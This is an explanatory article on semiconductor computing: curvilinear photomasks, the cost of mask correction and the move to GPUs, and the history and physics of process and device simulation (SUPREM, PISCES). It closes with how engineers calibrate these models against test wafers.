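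The eBeam Initiative, an industry group whose managing sponsor is D2S, surveys specialists every year. In 2021, 71 percent thought that leading mask shops could handle at least a limited number of curved masks (Semiconductor Digest, 2021). Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market* reports that 77 percent of respondents in 2025 expected them to do so in high-volume manufacturing by the end of 2026. The questions differ slightly, but neither result implies that most masks will soon be curved.

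Reports from 2026 are more optimistic. In Semiconductor Engineering's *A New Fracture Engine For Curvilinear Masks And MULTIGON Mask Data*, Synopsys describes curved masks as "rapidly moving into high-volume production", although it sells software for them and doesn't say how many chipmakers have adopted them. AZoM's *New Computational Lithography Model Preserves Physical Covariance for Curvilinear Mask Layouts* also reports growing use in manufacturing and describes a new full-chip model of how light passes through a thick mask with curved edges. Older programs could save time by assuming that nearly all edges were horizontal or vertical.

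Run time is still the main obstacle to wider use, according to Chen and colleagues, and file size is another. A traditional mask file approximates a curve with short straight segments, and for nodes below 5 nanometers a single layer can take up terabytes. A new standard, MULTIGON, lets the file store the curves themselves. Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026) nevertheless lists keeping files small without losing accuracy as a continuing challenge.

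Mask shops also have trouble inspecting finished masks, because their machines cannot always distinguish an intended wiggle from a defect. Measuring the masks is harder too, since a curved shape has no single width. Engineers can extract the shape's whole outline from an electron microscope image and compare it with the design at many points, but this takes far more computing. TSMC reduces the work by measuring widths where the edges are nearly straight and analyzing the full outline only around tight curves.

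## The computing bill for masks, and the move to GPUs

Chipmakers correct masks in data centers that hold thousands of processors, and each new node has needed more calculation than the one before. Processors have also become cheaper, so the bill rises or falls depending on whether the amount of calculation grows faster than processor prices fall. Since 2023 NVIDIA has promoted its GPUs as a cheaper replacement for ordinary processors, or CPUs. The gains it reports range from 20 percent to more than a hundredfold, depending on what it counts.

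### Why each node needs more calculation

New nodes put more shapes on each mask. Buehler-Garcia of Synopsys reports in *Scaling Computational Lithography with GPUs & AI* (2026) that density has recently increased by 20 percent per node. AI chips have also grown to the largest area a scanner can expose at once, about 858 square millimeters, and some designs now use two pieces of silicon that size. Chips also need more masks than before, partly because of multiple patterning. NVIDIA's H100 processor needs 89 masks, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond*.

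Each shape also takes more computation. In *Future challenges in computational lithography*, written in the mid-2000s for Semiconductor Digest, Jim Wiley of Brion estimated that correcting an advanced microprocessor took about 10 CPU-years if the program assumed perfect focus and dose, and would take about 100 if it let both vary. He wrote that chipmakers were already running the software on hundreds or thousands of CPUs and still gave up accuracy to finish in time.

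The models have also grown. Buehler-Garcia notes that each node adds physical effects, such as the thickness of the mask or stray light in EUV scanners, to those already modeled. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), at NVIDIA and imec, note in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* that EUV also requires a finer simulation grid. Curved masks add more work because ILT searches over the whole mask and curved edges are harder to store and check than straight ones.

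How fast the work grows also depends on the software. In 2010 Word and Zhang, at Mentor Graphics, estimated that correction would take 1,000 times as much computing at 22 nanometers as at 65 if nothing were done to limit the growth. A design that kept 200 CPUs busy at 65 nanometers would have needed 200,000 at 22. In their tests, however, run times rose less than tenfold.

Much of the difference came from a change of method. Older programs calculated the image only at chosen points near the edges, so their work grew with the number of edges and the complexity of the model. From 45 nanometers on, it was usually faster to calculate the whole image on a regular grid. As in Brion's machines, the optics set the grid spacing, so packing more shapes into the same area adds little computation to the simulation. Mentor combined the new method with better code, newer CPUs and accelerator chips. Mentor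 sold the software and chose the test designs, but its result still shows how a forecast can be wrong by a factor of a hundred if it assumes the algorithm won't change.

### Intel's record of mask computing

The best public data on computing for tapeout over many process nodes comes from Intel. Tapeout is the last stage of chip design, in which engineers turn the finished layout into mask data. Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues (2025), in *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy*, report that Intel's computing capacity for tapeout grew 631-fold between about 2005 and 2024. Intel advanced seven generations in that time, from its 65-nanometer process to 18A, so capacity grew on average by a factor of about 2.5 per generation.

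This measures capacity, so it doesn't show how many processor-hours one chip needed. It would also rise if Intel designed more chips or kept more machines in reserve. Other charts plot run time by node, including those by Buehler-Garcia and by Yu (in *Large Scale VLSI Mask Optimization*, 2023), but they are estimates with no published method.

The usual figure for a single recent chip comes from NVIDIA (2024), which puts a typical mask set at 30 million or more CPU-hours, or about 3,400 CPU-years. That is 340 times Wiley's estimate of 10 CPU-years, but the two figures are not comparable. Wiley counted the CPUs of his time and described the calculation for one microprocessor at ideal settings, while NVIDIA doesn't define a CPU-hour or name the chip. NVIDIA probably counts each processor core separately. It also says the work takes tens of billions of CPU-hours a year, which would keep more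 than a million servers running nonstop if those were server-hours.

A rough check suggests that 30 million hours is plausible. It works out to about 340,000 hours for each of 89 masks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Up Computational Lithography With The Power And Parallelism Of GPUs* cites users who need more than 10,000 cores for several days to calculate one ILT mask. Three days would be at least 720,000 core-hours, but most of a chip's masks are simpler, so the average should be lower.

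### Demand against price

The change in the bill from one node to the next is

new bill / old bill = growth in demand / fall in price

Here the growth in demand is the factor by which the amount of computing rises, and the fall in price is the factor by which a unit of computing gets cheaper. For example, if demand triples at each node while the price halves, the bill rises by a factor of 3/2, or 1.5, per node, and by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, over five nodes.

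According to Intel's records, the amount of computing it used for chip design as a whole grew 35-fold between 2010 and 2024. The cost per unit of computing fell by 96 percent, counting staff, buildings, storage and networks as well as servers. Total spending therefore rose by only 33 percent.

The bill for tapeout alone has to be estimated. Intel's chart leaves some points undated, but tapeout computing capacity in 2010 was probably between 13 and 21 times the starting level, so it grew 31- to 48-fold from 2010 to 2024. Intel's processes advanced about five generations in that period, from 32 nanometers to 18A. If tapeout computing became cheaper as fast as the rest of Intel's design computing, its bill rose by between 16 and 80 percent.

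| | Demand grows per node | Price falls per node | Bill per node | Bill over five nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | × 3 | ÷ 2 | × 1.5 | × 7.6 |
| Intel tapeout, 2010–2024 (estimate) | × 2.0 to 2.2 | ÷ 1.9 | × 1.0 to 1.1 | × 1.2 to 1.8 |

At Intel, cheaper computing nearly kept up with demand. Part of the fall in price came directly from better chips. *High Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (Krishnapura, Nallapa and colleagues, 2009) describes tests in which 30 servers with Intel's 2006 processors needed 11 to 12 minutes for an OPC workload. By early 2009, six newer servers could do a similar job in slightly less time, with a quarter of the power. Intel runs this work on its own processors, so its chips help produce the masks for its later chips. Management also helped lower the price. For example, Intel redesigned its servers so that it could replace the processor and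 memory without the rest, which cut the cost of an upgrade by at least 44 percent.

The estimate covers only Intel, which had manufacturing trouble for part of the period. If Intel had introduced new nodes faster, prices would have had less time to fall between them.

### Moving the whole calculation to GPUs

A GPU does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which suits image simulation. Companies including D2S had tried GPUs for mask work well before NVIDIA's current effort, but usually for only part of the job. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) found that GPUs could run out of memory when several programs shared them, or sit idle while CPUs moved the edges. Better scheduling shortened the run by up to 23 percent when memory had run out.

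Speeding up only the simulation brings a limited gain, for a reason that the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original run time that moves to the faster machine, and s is how many times faster that share then runs. Simulation often takes about half the run time in OPC. If p is 0.5, the overall speedup cannot exceed 2, however fast the simulation runs. A speedup of 50 requires moving at least 98 percent of the original run time. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite a 2024 test by another group that reached a speedup of 5.3 by moving simulation alone, but that program left out the mask rule checks and some of the geometry that production needs.

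The rest of the work is mostly geometry, such as merging shapes, finding neighbors and checking that no gap is too narrow for the mask maker. This is awkward on a GPU because two edges that cross on the mask may be far apart in memory, and the processor wastes time fetching them. Rule checks are also harder. A CPU program moves one edge at a time and checks it against its neighbors. If a GPU moves thousands of edges at once, two facing edges may each make a move that would be legal on its own but together close the gap.

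In March 2023, NVIDIA announced cuLitho, a library of GPU programs for mask calculation. It sorts shapes into nested boxes so that a search can skip most of the mask, and it shares information between neighboring edges as they move. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that merging shapes and similar operations run 34 times as fast as on CPUs, rule checks 33 times as fast, and neighbor searches 165 times as fast. The data also has to stay on the GPU, because an H200, the model they used, reads its own memory at 4.3 terabytes per second, while an ordinary connection to the CPU carries only 128 gigabytes per second, about a thirty-fourth as much.

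A neural network shortens the calculation further. The team trained it on masks that had gone through 16 rounds of ordinary correction to predict how far each edge would end up moving. The usual loop starts from this prediction, as it does with the networks used in ILT, and then needs half as many rounds.

On 25 test layouts for imec's 3-nanometer node, the GPU program ran on average 34 times as fast as the CPU program, and 57 times as fast with the network, not counting the time to train it. The layouts covered 22 square millimeters in all, less than 3 percent of a full exposure field.

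### A hundredfold, or 20 to 50 percent?

When NVIDIA announced cuLitho, it said that 500 of its DGX H100 systems could do the work of 40,000 CPU systems, using 5 megawatts instead of 35. DCD's *TSMC and Synopsys use Nvidia cuLitho in chip production* reports that NVIDIA claimed a speedup of up to 40 times then. A year later, NVIDIA put the number of GPU systems needed at 350. It also reported speedups of 45 times for curved masks and nearly 60 times for rectangular ones in tests with TSMC, and a further doubling from generative AI. It said that TSMC and Synopsys were taking cuLitho into production.

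These speedups and machine counts don't include the cost of the machines. The 2026 study also estimates what a chipmaker would need to correct 30 full-size layers a day.

| | CPUs | GPUs | CPU figure / GPU figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 40,690 | 353 | 115 |
| Run time (GPU = 1) | 57 | 1 | 57 |
| Power | 37.6 MW | 2.9 MW | 13 |
| Racks | 1,403 | 118 | 12 |
| Computing cost per layer (GPU = 1) | 5.7 | 1 | 5.7 |

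All five comparisons describe the same hypothetical data center, yet the largest ratio is 20 times the smallest. The server count is the least informative, because each GPU server draws about nine times as much power as a CPU server and its chips are far more expensive. A chipmaker deciding what to buy would care most about the cost per layer.

NVIDIA reports a much smaller gain for TSMC's actual use. Its June 2026 announcement gives an improvement of 20 to 50 percent in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" over CPUs, with the same cost of ownership. NVIDIA doesn't specify which of the two improved by how much, or on which masks.

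Speedup, work per dollar and cycle time can differ widely. If a GPU server were 50 times as fast as a CPU server but cost 40 times as much to own, it would do 25 percent more work per dollar. Cycle time also includes steps that don't run on the GPU. If correction took up 30 percent of a cycle, running correction 57 times as fast would shorten the cycle by 29 percent. Both examples are hypothetical, and NVIDIA has not explained why its study showed a 5.7-fold improvement in cost while TSMC's gain is so much smaller. But NVIDIA has no reason to understate the benefit to its most important supplier, so the TSMC figure, though vague, is probably the better guide to what GPUs have brought a chipmaker in production.

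Independent figures are scarce. In 2024 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, praised "great leaps in performance" without giving numbers. Buehler-Garcia equates one H200 system with 20 CPU systems and says that it needs half the power, a far smaller advantage than in NVIDIA's study. Synopsys has a commercial interest, since it sells the correction program that NVIDIA accelerated, and the two companies may have compared different servers. Buehler-Garcia also says that GPUs' price premium over CPUs is shrinking, which implies that GPUs still cost more.

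### What chipmakers did with cheaper computing

Intel's bill for design computing was a third higher in 2024 than in 2010, although each unit of work had become far cheaper. Intel says its data center strategy saved $11.41 billion over that period, but any savings on design computing must be relative to what the same work would otherwise have cost.

Chipmakers used some of the computing to finish sooner. According to Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design*, tapeout took 25 days for its first 65-nanometer processor and 10 days for its first 45-nanometer one, after it had built a computing system dedicated to tapeout. Intel put the system's net value at $44.72 million. Delays can make a product miss its market, and *An economic analysis for optimal distributed computing resources for mask synthesis* (2005) warns that even a few days could be very costly. Still, the 15 days saved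 are few compared with the 14 to 20 weeks that a wafer can spend in an advanced factory. The saving may be larger while engineers are developing a process, because many changes in the factory require them to correct the masks again.

Chipmakers also used cheaper computing to calculate harder masks. In the NVIDIA and imec study, the CPU program corrected the masks only for perfect focus. When the GPU program corrected for three focus settings instead, its average speedup over the CPU program fell from 57 times to 24. If cost scales with run time, the harder masks would still cost less than half as much to compute on GPUs as the simpler ones did on CPUs.

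The team then printed both sets of masks at imec and took 7,350 electron microscope images. The two sets printed about equally well at best focus, but away from it the simpler masks left some lines pinched and others joined together. The more complex masks increased the average depth of focus from 59 to 80 nanometers, or 35 percent, and reduced the average error in line width from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometers.

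These are measurements on wafers, so they are much stronger evidence of a benefit than a speedup is. But the benefit came from correcting for several focus settings, which CPUs could also have done given enough time, though Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call that prohibitively expensive. Still, software companies had offered correction for focus and dose errors since the 2000s, so a chipmaker already using it on its most difficult layers would gain less than 35 percent.

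The engineers also had to supervise the extra computing. Correcting a line for one focus error could make it merge with its neighbor at the opposite focus error, so they wrote special rules for these conflicts. They pulled facing line ends back by 1 nanometer and stopped the program from moving the sides of short lines to fix errors at their ends. They also switched off some of the corrections near wide power lines, where tiny changes to the mask had large effects on the wafer.

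## Simulating processes and transistors, from SUPREM and PISCES onward

Mask software predicts only the outline of a printed pattern. Whether the transistor works also depends on how deep the implanted atoms lie, how thick the oxide is and how electrons move through the finished structure. Engineers calculate these with two kinds of TCAD software. A process simulator takes the doses, energies, temperatures and times of the manufacturing steps and produces a cross-section of the device. A device simulator then applies voltages to the contacts in that cross-section and calculates the currents. Duane adds in *The Role of TCAD in Compact Modeling* that engineers can then reduce the currents to a few coefficients for simulating circuits.

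### From recipe to structure

*SUPREM II* (Antoniadis, Hansen and Dutton, 1978) describes an early process simulator from Stanford University. A user could usually specify a manufacturing step in fewer than 60 characters. The program returned the concentrations of up to three dopants (added atoms such as boron or arsenic) at up to 400 depths below the surface.

For an implant, SUPREM II starts from a bell curve whose two sides can have different widths. Some boron ions slip along open channels in the crystal and travel deeper than the curve predicts, so for boron the program adds a tail whose shape comes from experiments.

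Chipmakers then heat the wafer to repair the crystal, which also makes the dopants spread. At low concentrations they follow Fick's second law:

∂C/∂t = D ∂²C/∂x²

C is the concentration at depth x, t is time and D is the diffusion coefficient, which rises steeply with temperature. The typical distance that a dopant spreads is √(Dt). For boron at 1,000 °C, D is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimeters per second, so 30 minutes in a furnace gives

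√(1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 1,800) = 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ cm, or 52 nanometers

A 10-second anneal at the same temperature gives 4 nanometers. Spreading by 52 nanometers did little harm to a transistor 2 micrometers long, but it would ruin one with a 30-nanometer gate. An engineer can rule out the furnace without using a wafer. The estimate for the short anneal is less reliable because implantation knocks silicon atoms out of place, and until the damage heals, these loose atoms help boron move much faster than the formula predicts.

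The formula also fails at high concentrations, where charged defects in the crystal speed up diffusion. SUPREM II uses

D = Di (1 + βf) / (1 + β)

Di is the value of D at low concentration. f is the ratio of the number of charge carriers that the dopant supplies to the number in pure silicon at the same temperature, and β sets how strongly charged defects affect diffusion. The program uses a β of 3 for boron and 100 for arsenic. Where f is 10, arsenic diffuses 9.9 times as fast as at low concentration and spreads about three times as far. Because D varies with depth and changes as the dopants move, the program has to advance in small time steps.

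Heating silicon in oxygen or steam grows an oxide layer, whose thickness Z follows

Z² + AZ = B(t + τ)

A and B depend on the temperature and the gas, and τ accounts for any oxide already present. A thin layer grows at a steady rate, limited by the reaction at the silicon surface. As the layer thickens, oxygen takes longer to diffuse through it and growth slows. With textbook values for steam at 1,000 °C (A = 0.226 micrometers, B = 0.287 square micrometers per hour), one hour produces 0.43 micrometers of oxide and four hours only 0.96. The growing oxide consumes silicon to a depth of 44 percent of the oxide's thickness, so the boundary between them moves while dopants cross it.

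Some of the physics was guesswork. Antoniadis and colleagues call one of their phosphorus formulas an empirical fit, and they set the rate at which dopants cross a moving oxide boundary arbitrarily because no one had a meaningful value for it. Users could substitute their own values.

### From structure to current

A device simulator has to find the electric potential and the densities of electrons and holes (missing electrons, which behave like positive charges) throughout the transistor. In one dimension, the equations for electrons are

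d²ψ/dx² = −(q/ε)(p − n + N)

J = −qμn dψ/dx + qD dn/dx

∂n/∂t = (1/q) dJ/dx − R

The first is Poisson's equation, which gives the potential ψ from the charge of the holes p, the electrons n and the fixed dopants N, where q is the magnitude of the electron's charge and ε is the permittivity of silicon. The second gives the electron current J as the sum of drift in the electric field, where μ is the mobility, and diffusion from regions of higher electron concentration to regions of lower concentration. In the third, the continuity equation, electrons accumulate wherever more flow in than flow out or recombine with holes, where R is the net recombination rate. Holes have their own versions of the second and third equations.

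The equations are coupled because the potential moves the electrons, and the electrons' charge changes the potential. A program can solve for one, use the result to update the other, and repeat until they agree. It can also adjust all the unknowns together.

Early programs had a more basic problem. They calculated the densities only at grid points, and the obvious way to get the current between two points is to assume that the density changes along a straight line. For points a distance h apart, this gives

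J = (qD/h) [(1 − u/2) n₂ − (1 + u/2) n₁]

where u is the potential difference between the points divided by the thermal voltage, about 0.026 volts at room temperature. Suppose the potential rises by 0.1 volts, so u is about 4, and no current flows. The correct density at the second point is e⁴, or 55, times that at the first. The straight-line formula gives −3 times, a negative number of electrons. Avoiding this requires steps of less than about 0.05 volts, or around a hundred grid intervals for a 5-volt drop.

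In 1969, Donald Scharfetter and Hermann Gummel published a better formula in a study of a microwave diode. They assumed that the current and the field, instead of the slope of the density, stay constant between neighboring points. The current equation then has an exact solution:

J = (qD/h) [B(u) n₂ − B(−u) n₁], where B(u) = u / (eᵘ − 1)

B is always positive, and when no current flows the formula gives the correct ratio of 55. A program could therefore use a much coarser grid without producing negative densities, which saved most of the computation that a finer grid would have required on existing computers. *Driving Four Decades of TCAD Innovation*, by Guichard, Weinbub and colleagues, lists the method among the most important early advances in device simulation.

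### Public research and commercial programs

Robert Dutton and James Plummer led the Stanford work, much of it with money from the US Army. In his final report to the Army Research Office, *Computer Modeling of Complete IC Fabrication Process*, Dutton (1987) writes that the office had largely funded the original SUPREM program and that its support had helped produce 13 doctorates in nearly ten years. By then the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, was supporting the silicon models, and DARPA, the defense research agency, was supporting the gallium arsenide models. Device simulation had less support. Government and industry together paid for fewer than three full-time staff, and Dutton thought the group needed about three times as much.

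In early 1986, the group released SUPREM 4, which handled two-dimensional cross-sections. It had developed a general second version of its device simulator, PISCES, in 1984 and 1985. PISCES could handle trenches and uneven oxide, but it needed 8 megabytes of memory. Each set of voltages took several minutes on a workstation, so a current curve with 20 points took an hour or more.

Other groups developed process simulators in parallel. According to *TCAD*, a history from Germany's Fraunhofer research organization (Lorenz, 2023), Fraunhofer's ICECREM program simulated implants, diffusion and oxidation, as SUPREM did. Berkeley's SAMPLE simulated lithography, etching and deposition. In 1985, Fraunhofer's COMPOSITE became the first program to combine the two kinds of simulation. That year the Fraunhofer institute's main computer had 8 megabytes of memory, and a disk of about 400 megabytes cost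 around 100,000 German marks. The institute later took part in 36 projects funded solely by the European Commission.

Companies turned the research programs into products. Technology Modeling Associates (TMA), founded in 1979, sold versions of SUPREM and PISCES, and Silvaco later licensed the same programs from Stanford. Integrated Systems Engineering (ISE), in Zurich, built largely on two European research projects, DESSIS and PROMPT. Avant!, which also sold mask-correction software, bought TMA. Synopsys then bought Avant! and later ISE. Minixhofer's *Introduction and State-Of-The-Art* put Synopsys's market share after the ISE purchase at more than 80 percent.

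### Choosing between process options

*Computer-Aided Process Modeling for Design and Process Control* (Dutton, Fahey and colleagues, 1983) reports that companies were simulating thousands of process steps a month by the early 1980s. The companies wanted to cut development costs and get more reproducible results. But Lorenz recalls that industry did not consider TCAD important in the 1970s and 1980s. A thousand one-dimensional runs took little computing time, so companies could have run that many without relying much on the results.

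Latch-up is a clearer example of what designers could use simulation to decide. CMOS circuits place two opposite types of transistor side by side, which creates an unwanted switch made of four alternating layers of silicon. A disturbance can turn this switch on. It then carries a large current until it loses power, and the current can destroy the chip. Moving the transistors apart makes the switch harder to trigger but the chip larger.

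Stanford researchers used PISCES to calculate the trigger current at a range of spacings and plotted the results against measurements. The simulation also showed the current's path, which measurements at the contacts cannot reveal. In one case the current flowed mainly downward through the silicon, and in another much of it flowed sideways. The path matters because a barrier that blocks sideways current may do little to stop downward current. The group then used PISCES to study which process choices made latch-up less likely, and Dutton counts dozens of papers in which other groups used the program on the same problem.

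The spacing also depends on the n-well, the doped region that holds one of the two types of transistor. Making it deep enough takes hours of heating, during which it also spreads sideways. By the √(Dt) formula, phosphorus spreads about 1.2 micrometers in 10 hours at 1,150 °C, which was about the size of the transistors themselves. Stanford researchers used SUPREM 4 to simulate different ways of making the well, and in 1986 proposed new ones based on the results.

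Industrial engineers had already used the one-dimensional programs to optimize BiCMOS, a process that makes two different kinds of transistor on one chip. Both kinds go through many of the same heating steps, so an anneal that suits one can spoil the other. With quick simulations at several places on the chip, engineers can rule out such a recipe before trying it. But Dutton does not report that a chipmaker rejected an option based on simulation alone, and he considered continuing experiments essential to making SUPREM 4 useful.

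### Simulation engineers inside Intel's process groups

Stettler (2014) calls simulation Intel's "other fab" in the subtitle of the talk *Device and process modeling*, and writes that Intel has placed TCAD engineers in the working groups that develop its processes since the company began. Intel was founded in 1968, before SUPREM existed, so the first of these engineers must have used much simpler models.

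This arrangement has an advantage that Stettler's abstract does not spell out. A simulation engineer in the group knows which options are under discussion, can compare them before the next wafers start, and then learns from the measurements where the model was wrong. An outside software company seldom sees the options or the measurements. *Process modeling for advanced device technologies* (Cea, Botelho and colleagues, 2014) describes how Intel uses simulation to assess current and future options for the shape, doping and mechanical stress of transistors. Stress matters because stretching or squeezing silicon can make electrons or holes move faster through it.

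Intel still hires people to write physical models and run process, device and circuit simulations, according to its job notice *TCAD Research Engineer*. TSMC has a separate TCAD division. In *Expanding Role of Predictive TCAD in Advanced Technology Development*, Wu and Diaz say the division's work had grown beyond predicting a device from its process recipe to topics TCAD had not traditionally covered.

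### From smooth profiles to atoms and waves

Simulating more dimensions takes much more computation. A grid with 100 points in each direction has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a million in three. Guichard and colleagues, at Silvaco, show a stress simulation of nine layers of wiring over an area 13 micrometers square, with 11 million grid points, compared with at most 400 in SUPREM II.

Three-dimensional process simulation is also hard to make reliable, because layers change shape, merge or disappear during the process, and the grid has to be updated to match. TAURUS-PROCESS, an ambitious commercial program, used the level-set method that Luminescent applied to masks, but Minixhofer judged that it was not yet a stable three-dimensional simulator.

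Changes in manufacturing could also make a model less useful. Chipmakers once isolated transistors by growing oxide between them, and Lorenz describes how simulators became able to predict the oxide's shape in three dimensions. Demand for those simulations fell sharply when the industry switched to oxide-filled trenches, then revived when researchers began using oxidation to thin silicon nanowires.

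As transistors shrank further, smooth dopant profiles no longer described them accurately. A region 20 nanometers long, 20 wide and 10 deep, doped at 10¹⁸ atoms per cubic centimeter, contains four dopant atoms on average. One transistor may have two and its neighbor six, and the positions of the atoms also matter. Simulators therefore began to track individual atoms and defects, often with kinetic Monte Carlo methods, which choose each jump at random, with probabilities set by the calculated jump rates.

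The drift and diffusion equations for current also become inaccurate in very small devices, because they describe average motion after many collisions and an electron may cross a short channel with only a few. The Boltzmann transport equation tracks how many electrons move at each speed and in each direction. In a very thin channel, electrons also behave like confined waves and can occupy only certain patterns, or modes. A version called the subband Boltzmann equation treats each mode separately.

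In *Is there anything left to do in TCAD?*, Stanojević, Schanovsky and colleagues report that their subband program takes up to 30 minutes to simulate a nanowire transistor 5 nanometers thick, but one to two days for a FinFET of practical size, whose channel is an upright fin of silicon. The run time grows roughly as the fourth power of the channel's cross-sectional area, so doubling the area makes the calculation about 16 times as long. Because engineers may need to compare hundreds of designs, they use the slow program mainly to adjust a simpler drift-diffusion model, which they then use for routine simulations. Dutton (1999), in *TCAD*, had already called for such a hierarchy, with detailed models informing simpler ones.

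Full quantum transport takes far longer to simulate. The usual method, non-equilibrium Green's functions (NEGF), solves wave equations separately for each electron energy. To include random roughness on the channel's surface, researchers often have to simulate hundreds or thousands of slightly different devices and average the results. Guichard and colleagues consider a full quantum description necessary for channels of a few nanometers, but practical only with algorithms that simplify the calculation. Stanojević and colleagues doubt that NEGF is the natural next step, partly because its usual treatment of electrons scattering off vibrating atoms relies on the same approximation as their own method. Each team works for a company that sells the kind of program it favors. The simpler method is better suited to everyday use because it runs faster, but engineers may need full quantum transport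 for devices dominated by wave effects.

Stanojević and colleagues consider accurate simulation of transport in silicon to be limited by algorithms, because physicists had studied the necessary material properties by the 1970s. Simulations of new channel materials are limited mostly by data. For example, researchers do not agree on the parameters for molybdenum disulfide, which forms sheets a few atoms thick. Simulations of it long predicted much higher mobility than experiments found, though the gap has narrowed recently because experimenters made better devices.

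### GPUs, chemistry and digital twins

A three-dimensional device simulation spends most of its run time solving large sets of linear equations. The best method for a single processor core works largely in sequence, so it is poorly suited to a GPU. Methods that run well in parallel work best on simple diffusion problems and less well on strongly nonlinear ones. Even so, NVIDIA reported in 2025 that its B200 processor ran Synopsys's device simulator 12 times as fast as comparable CPUs did, and Synopsys's atomic-scale program 15 times as fast.

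In June 2026, NVIDIA reported an average 50-fold speedup for TSMC's chemistry simulations, the largest recent figure. TSMC runs them with cuEST, an NVIDIA library that speeds up density functional theory, a method of calculating how electrons are distributed around a group of atoms. Engineers can use the results to choose materials or as inputs to a transistor simulator, but cuEST does not simulate a whole transistor. Applied Materials says such calculations often take hours or days on CPUs, and sometimes weeks. At 50 times the speed, a two-week run would finish in about seven hours.

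NVIDIA does not say what hardware or software TSMC used for comparison. In its own tests, NVIDIA compared one GPU with the program PSI4 running on 56 CPU cores, using ball-shaped pieces of benzene crystal as the test molecules. The time a conventional density functional calculation takes grows with roughly the cube of the number of atoms, so a 50-fold speedup lets a chemist study only about 3.7 times as many atoms in the same time. The gain is greater when screening many small candidates.

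GPUs also help simulate how etching and deposition shape a surface. Applied Materials reports that its program for this runs up to 35 times faster on GPUs, so a weeklong study can be finished the same day. The company then trains a neural network on the results so that engineers can get answers almost instantly. The industry calls such a model a digital twin. Guichard and colleagues describe one that predicts how the stacked layers of a flash memory deform when engineers change the process. A simulation specialist builds the twin, and factory engineers can then use it without learning TCAD. Evertiq's *Silvaco partners with Nvidia to advance physics-based digital twins* (2026) reported in July that the two companies would develop the approach together.

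Stanojević and colleagues are more cautious. A simulator turns a short recipe into millions of numbers, and a network that predicted them all would have to fill in most of the detail, as an image generator does from a prompt. The successful networks have instead predicted a few quantities for one kind of device. They also need simulations for training. If training takes 300 simulations and an optimizer could find a good design with the same number, the network saves nothing on the first search. Stanojević and colleagues found that in some two-dimensional cases the method saved nearly as much computing as the training required, but in three dimensions the training simulations may still take too much computing. Engineers gain more if they can reuse the network for later searches, until a new material or process step requires new training data.

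## Why test wafers stayed necessary

Chipmakers' simulators contain numbers that engineers can get only by measuring wafers, such as how a particular resist develops or how fast a plasma etches a particular film. Engineers therefore calibrate the models against test wafers, and must recalibrate them whenever the process changes enough to make the old numbers wrong.

### Calibrating a mask model

The resist formula is the part of an OPC model that needs calibration. De Bisschop describes how engineers at imec set the formula's parameters for a wiring layer at the 20-nanometer node.

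Engineers first choose a set of test patterns, which has to represent every shape a designer might draw yet be small enough to measure. A common method is to describe each candidate by a few properties of its calculated image, such as the highest and lowest brightness near an edge and how steeply the brightness changes. Patterns with similar values should behave alike in the resist, so one can stand in for many. In one case at imec, a model fitted to about 150 patterns chosen this way had an error only about 10 percent larger than that of a model fitted to about 4,000.

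The factory then prints the test mask, and an electron microscope measures the patterns. In De Bisschop's experience, even a few percent of wrong measurements can compromise the whole model. The microscope causes some of the errors, because its beam shrinks the resist. The imec team averages repeated measurements, rejects patterns that are too sensitive to dose and corrects misplaced measurements by hand.

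A program next looks for the parameters that give the smallest error over all N patterns:

error = √[Σj (mj − wj)² / N]

Here mj is the width that the model predicts for pattern j, and wj is the measured width. A small overall error can hide a complete failure on a few patterns, so engineers also count how many predictions fall within a tolerance. They repeat the count on patterns that they kept out of the fit. For the gaps at the ends of trenches, which later become wires, imec's model came within 2.5 nanometers for 96 percent of the calibration patterns but only 85 percent of the patterns kept out of the fit, even though the process had not changed. A fitted model goes out of date when engineers change the resist, the layers beneath it, the scanner settings or the type of mask.

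Some failures involve effects that the model cannot represent. Standard OPC models predict the resist's outline at a single height, so they cannot show sloped walls. In one imec test, a short trench almost disappeared after etching when the scanner was 50 nanometers out of focus in one direction. The resist's walls were sloped there. A slower three-dimensional simulator reproduced the slope and helped explain the failure after it had appeared on the wafer.

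Software companies responded by adding height to their fast models. De Bisschop judged in 2015 that the mathematics was essentially ready and that the real problem was getting calibration data. Engineers can cut a wafer and photograph the cross section, but this is slow and does not work for all the shapes they need. They can also calibrate the fast model against the slow simulator, but the fast model inherits the simulator's errors.

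Measurement remains a concern in recent work. *SegSEM* (2026) notes that widths alone don't describe modern layouts well enough, so engineers need the whole outline of each printed shape. Training an ordinary neural network to trace outlines in noisy microscope images would require a large set of labeled examples, which is too expensive, so *SegSEM* adapts an existing general-purpose image model. Even for their fast GPU program, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues first had to calibrate a model for one type of EUV scanner, in and out of focus.

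### Calibrating a process simulator

A process simulator contains more physics than an OPC model, but also more unknown parameters. To calibrate it for a boron implant, for example, engineers implant boron into a test wafer and heat it. They then wear away the surface with an ion beam and count the boron atoms that come off to find the concentration at each depth. They adjust the simulator's diffusion and damage parameters until the calculated profile matches the measured one. Once transistors are finished, they measure their currents and adjust the device simulator as well.

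The order of calibration matters because two errors can cancel. If the simulated channel contains too much boron, an engineer can still match the measured current by raising the electron mobility in the model. Both numbers are then wrong, and the simulation will fail when either the implant or the voltage changes. ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2009), a chapter of the semiconductor industry's international roadmap, identifies this as a difficulty in every area of modeling, because many physical effects act at once and only well-chosen experiments can separate them. Without such experiments, a model can fit the existing data but cannot predict new results. The measurements are also often incomplete, and a fitting program can stop at a local optimum, as it can in inverse lithography.

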